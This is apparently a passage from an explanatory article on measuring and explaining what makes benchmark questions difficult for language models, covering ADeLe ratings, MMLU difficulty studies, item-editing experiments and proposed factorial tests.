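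To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the items whose level is no higher on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit a falling curve, and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science, 3,785 items qualified. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 items would push its accuracy below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Testing other models wouldn't change its ability either, whereas abilities and weights in Fischer's model depend on all the test-takers in the table.

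The curve depends on an assumption that every model fails on very hard items, at level 20. The researchers add an imaginary point there and give it half of the total weight in the fit. The strongest of the 15 models still solved many items at level 5, so the level at which their curves cross 50% depends partly on the imaginary point.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model to predict, from an item's ratings, whether the model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

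| What the prediction uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A single rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On items from benchmarks left out of training, the ratings clearly outperformed both methods that used the text directly. GPT-4o was the most predictable model, with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.85 and 0.83. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88%. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, not accuracy on new ones.

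The last row is the most useful comparison for judging the 18 scales. It uses only GPT-4o's overall rating of how difficult each question was. That single rating did much worse than the full set of ratings on familiar tasks, but only 0.05 worse on new benchmarks. Much of what carries over to a new benchmark may therefore be a general impression of difficulty, which the scales were supposed to break down into parts.

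As with the probes Bulut tested, the AUROC on familiar tasks overstates how well the ratings distinguish items within a task, because most pairs of a right and a wrong answer come from different tasks.

### Separating demands from other sources of failure

Atypicality, volume and a nineteenth measure called unguessability deal with three of the confounders described earlier. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online, so if the rating is low, the model may have memorised the answer. Volume is the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. It is meant to identify items that combine many small tasks, such as ten additions that must all be right. Unguessability is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

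These three measures alone gave an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that features unrelated to what a benchmark is meant to test predict a large share of success and failure. But when they removed the three measures and kept the other 16, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. Both results can hold because atypicality and volume correlate strongly with the other ratings. Long, unusual items also tend to require more reasoning, and the predictions would be equally accurate whichever of these properties causes the failures.

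The separation is incomplete for two other reasons. GPT-4o judges atypicality by reading the question, without searching any training data. And a question can take a long time because it is one hard problem rather than many easy ones, in which case its high volume isn't extraneous.

### Is the explanation causal?

Zhou and colleagues say their method allows causal explanation. In their example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure and explain it by the second scale, where the item demands 4 and the system's ability is only 2.

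One objection is that a language model, GPT-4o, supplied the ratings. If GPT-4o rates an item as demanding because it can't solve it, its ratings partly reflect its own failures. The supplement has good evidence against this. Ratings by another model, DeepSeek-V3, predicted success almost as well, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o failed more often on items where its rating differed from the human consensus. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales but ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, and with only about 50 items per scale, the check could have missed a moderate link on some scales.

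A more serious objection is that the ratings may predict failure without identifying its cause. They describe the items as written, and nobody lowered the second demand from 4 to 1 to see whether the system would then succeed. Many of the scales rise and fall together, so a high rating for logic may predict failure because logical questions also require specialised knowledge, in which case simplifying the logic wouldn't help.

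Another result from Zhou and colleagues fits poorly with their example. They predicted success without any training by turning the gap between each ability and the matching demand into a chance of success, then averaging these chances. If one inadequate ability were enough to make a model fail, the best average should stay close to the lowest chance. The best of the three averages they compared had an AUROC of 0.76 and lay between the geometric mean and the ordinary mean, so strengths partly made up for weaknesses. This is only weak evidence against the example, because averaging also helps when individual ratings contain errors.

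### How much the text of a question explains

Explaining difficulty has proved much harder within a single benchmark than across ADeLe's items, which range from date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) applied the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 open-weight language models. This gave them a difficulty estimate for each of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They then tried to predict difficulty from nine features that a program can compute from the text, including the longest chain of reasoning operations, the distance between related words in a sentence, the rarity of the words and the share of words that are names.

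The nine features explained 3.57% of the variance in difficulty. The next table gives the cross-validation results, where each prediction is for questions left out of the fit.

| Predictor | Variance in difficulty explained |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6% |
| Nine features of the question | 3.3% |
| Eight features of the answer options | 6.8% |
| Both sets of features | 8.1% |
| Text encoder | 12.7% |
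| Subject label | 13.5% |
| Text encoder and subject label | 16.0% |

The text encoder is a small network that turns the question and its options into a list of numbers. Much of what it picked up was probably the subject, since it did slightly worse than the subject label alone. Among the features of the options, similarity mattered most. Questions were harder when a wrong option closely resembled the right one.

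Even the best combination of predictors leaves 84% of the variance in difficulty unexplained, and very little of that is noise. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulties from two separate groups of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99. The same questions are consistently hard for these models, for reasons that none of the predictors capture.

Some of those reasons may still be in the text. Paquin and Jain call the encoder's figure a ceiling on what anyone could predict from the text, but they used a small, general-purpose encoder. Adding the subject label improved the figure, even though a reader can usually tell the subject from the question. A stronger language model might do considerably better.

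Difficulty probably also depends on what the models have learned. Two questions can have the same grammar and equally common words while one is about a famous treaty and the other about an obscure one. Whether a model answers correctly then depends on how often the treaty appeared in its training data. Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly tests the recall of facts. This is plausible, but a large unexplained share of difficulty doesn't show it. To show it, they would need to measure how well known each fact is.

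Faults in the questions explain some more of the variation in difficulty. Paquin and Jain used an earlier check by other researchers, which covered 5,984 of the questions and flagged 6.25% as faulty. The flagged questions were on average 1.96 logits harder than the rest. If the same holds for the whole test, faults explain about 0.0625 × 0.9375 × 1.96² = 0.23 of a total variance of 5.0, or 4.5%, which is more than all nine features explain together.

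Low figures are also likely when a test combines so many subjects. Paquin and Jain note that studies of human test-takers have explained 10% to 30% of the variance within sets of similar items. In MMLU, the nine features explained 7.3% of the variance for science and mathematics questions and 3.6% for the rest. Science and mathematics questions with a higher share of names tended to be harder, but the share of names made no difference in other subjects. This was the only one of the nine contrasts that passed the strictest statistical test, but it suggests that Fischer's formula, which uses one set of weights for every item, is wrong for MMLU.

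### A joint model that failed

Paquin and Jain first estimated the difficulties and then explained them. They also tried to do both at once, as Fischer did, with an error term for each question and separate weights for the two groups of subjects, but they report that the results were not trustworthy. The error terms had a spread of 4.93 logits, more than twice the spread of the difficulties they were supposed to be part of. When the researchers ran the fitting for longer, two of the nine differences between the groups changed sign.

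They attribute the failure to the error terms, which could absorb whatever the features would otherwise have explained. The statistical model had 14,042 error terms, so it could fit the answers about equally well using many different feature weights. Fischer's original version avoids this problem because it has no error terms, but it would fit MMLU very badly.

The failure doesn't cast much doubt on the figure of 3.6%. Each difficulty is estimated from 1,000 answers, so treating it as known in the second stage does little harm. The failure matters more for the claim that features have different weights in different subjects, since a working joint model would have been the best test of that claim.

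### Explanations in words

Cui and colleagues had a language model propose the features. They used thousands of models' answers to estimate the difficulty of questions from three benchmarks, then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of easy and hard questions and asked it to explain the difference. Another model judged which questions each explanation applied to. The researchers split the questions into three parts, one to generate explanations, one to choose the best and one to test those.

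On GSM8K's school word problems, questions that fitted the explanation "multistep bookkeeping" were about 1.5 logits harder, and those that required working out a rate or percentage were about 2 logits harder. The largest effect, 3.7 logits, came from the explanation that the reference answer was wrong. This applied to only 1% of the questions, which were faulty rather than hard.

On the held-out questions, the explanations accounted for 37% of the variance in difficulty on GSM8K and 58% on a set of logic puzzles. A language model fine-tuned to predict difficulty from the text reached 36% and 65%. On Winogrande, a common-sense test of working out which person or thing a sentence refers to, the explanations accounted for only 9%, and the fine-tuned model did worse than guessing the average difficulty. The explanations' figures for GSM8K and the logic puzzles are far higher than those for MMLU.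 That may be because the explanations are better than features like word rarity, but both benchmarks also consist of similar problems that vary in the number of steps or objects and require very little obscure knowledge.

Medical exams are more like MMLU. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, cite an earlier study of 12,038 questions from the American licensing exam for doctors. That study's predictions from the text correlated at 0.32 with difficulty for human candidates, which is about 10% of the variance. They also cite a correlation of up to 0.87 for mathematics and reading questions, using features that teachers and other experts helped define. But those questions ranged from kindergarten to fifth grade, so a rough estimate of grade level would already predict a good deal of the difficulty.

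Xiong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 several hundred questions from that exam and from the one for physician assistants, along with their difficulty for candidates, and asked it to write guidelines for judging new questions. According to the guidelines, questions are easy when all the clues point to one typical answer and hard when some clues mislead or several options compete, while the length of the question and the number of options hardly matter. These explanations are sensible, but they didn't reliably help other language models judge held-out questions. With the guidelines, the models spread their ratings more widely and were generally better at sorting questions into broad bands, but not consistently better at ranking them. They were also more swayed by which question came first when comparing two.

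An explanation can therefore sound right to an expert and still add little to a prediction. By contrast, the subject label predicts better than any of the nine features but explains nothing about how a model goes wrong.

### Changing the items

Cui and colleagues also tested explanations of difficulty by editing questions. They took 50 test questions from each of two benchmarks, had a language model rewrite them to fit an explanation or to stop fitting it, and gave the old and new versions to 16 or 17 small models. One explanation was that a problem is hard when it involves four or more separate things. The language model added shirts to a shopping problem about shorts, trousers and shoes to make it harder, and removed one dog from a problem about four dogs to make it easier.

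| Benchmark | Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Harder | 45% | 30% |
| GSM8K | Easier | 26% | 58% |
| Logic puzzles | Harder | 61% | 37% |
| Logic puzzles | Easier | 37% | 65% |

This is much better evidence of causes than the correlations, but the rows aren't equally convincing. Models may do worse on a rewritten question because they had seen the original. On GSM8K, the surface rewrites that Li and colleagues collected lowered accuracy by about as much as the edits that made questions harder. The rise in accuracy after edits that made questions easier is harder to explain by rewriting alone.

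The edits also changed several things at once. Adding shirts to the problem adds another price, another multiplication, another addition and more text. The experiment shows that these changes together make the problem harder, but not which of them does.

To find out, an evaluator could write four versions of each problem, with three or six steps and with short or long wording. Suppose these are the results:

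| | Short wording | Long wording |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 73% | 62% |
| Six steps | 50% | 38% |

The extra steps lower accuracy by 1 logit and the long wording lowers it by 0.5, whichever version the evaluator starts from, so a sum like Fischer's is correct for these two features. In an ordinary benchmark, nearly all the six-step problems might also be long. A regression would then be based almost entirely on the difference between 73% and 38%, and couldn't determine how much of it was due to the steps. A fifth version, reworded but otherwise unchanged, would show how much accuracy falls from rewriting alone.

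Some features can't be changed separately in this way. If a question is hard because it depends on an obscure fact, replacing the fact with a famous one makes it a different question. The evaluator can instead state the fact in the prompt, as long as getting from the fact to the answer still takes some reasoning. If the model now correctly answers questions it used to get wrong, and an irrelevant fact of the same length doesn't help, it was failing because it hadn't learned the fact or didn't retrieve it.
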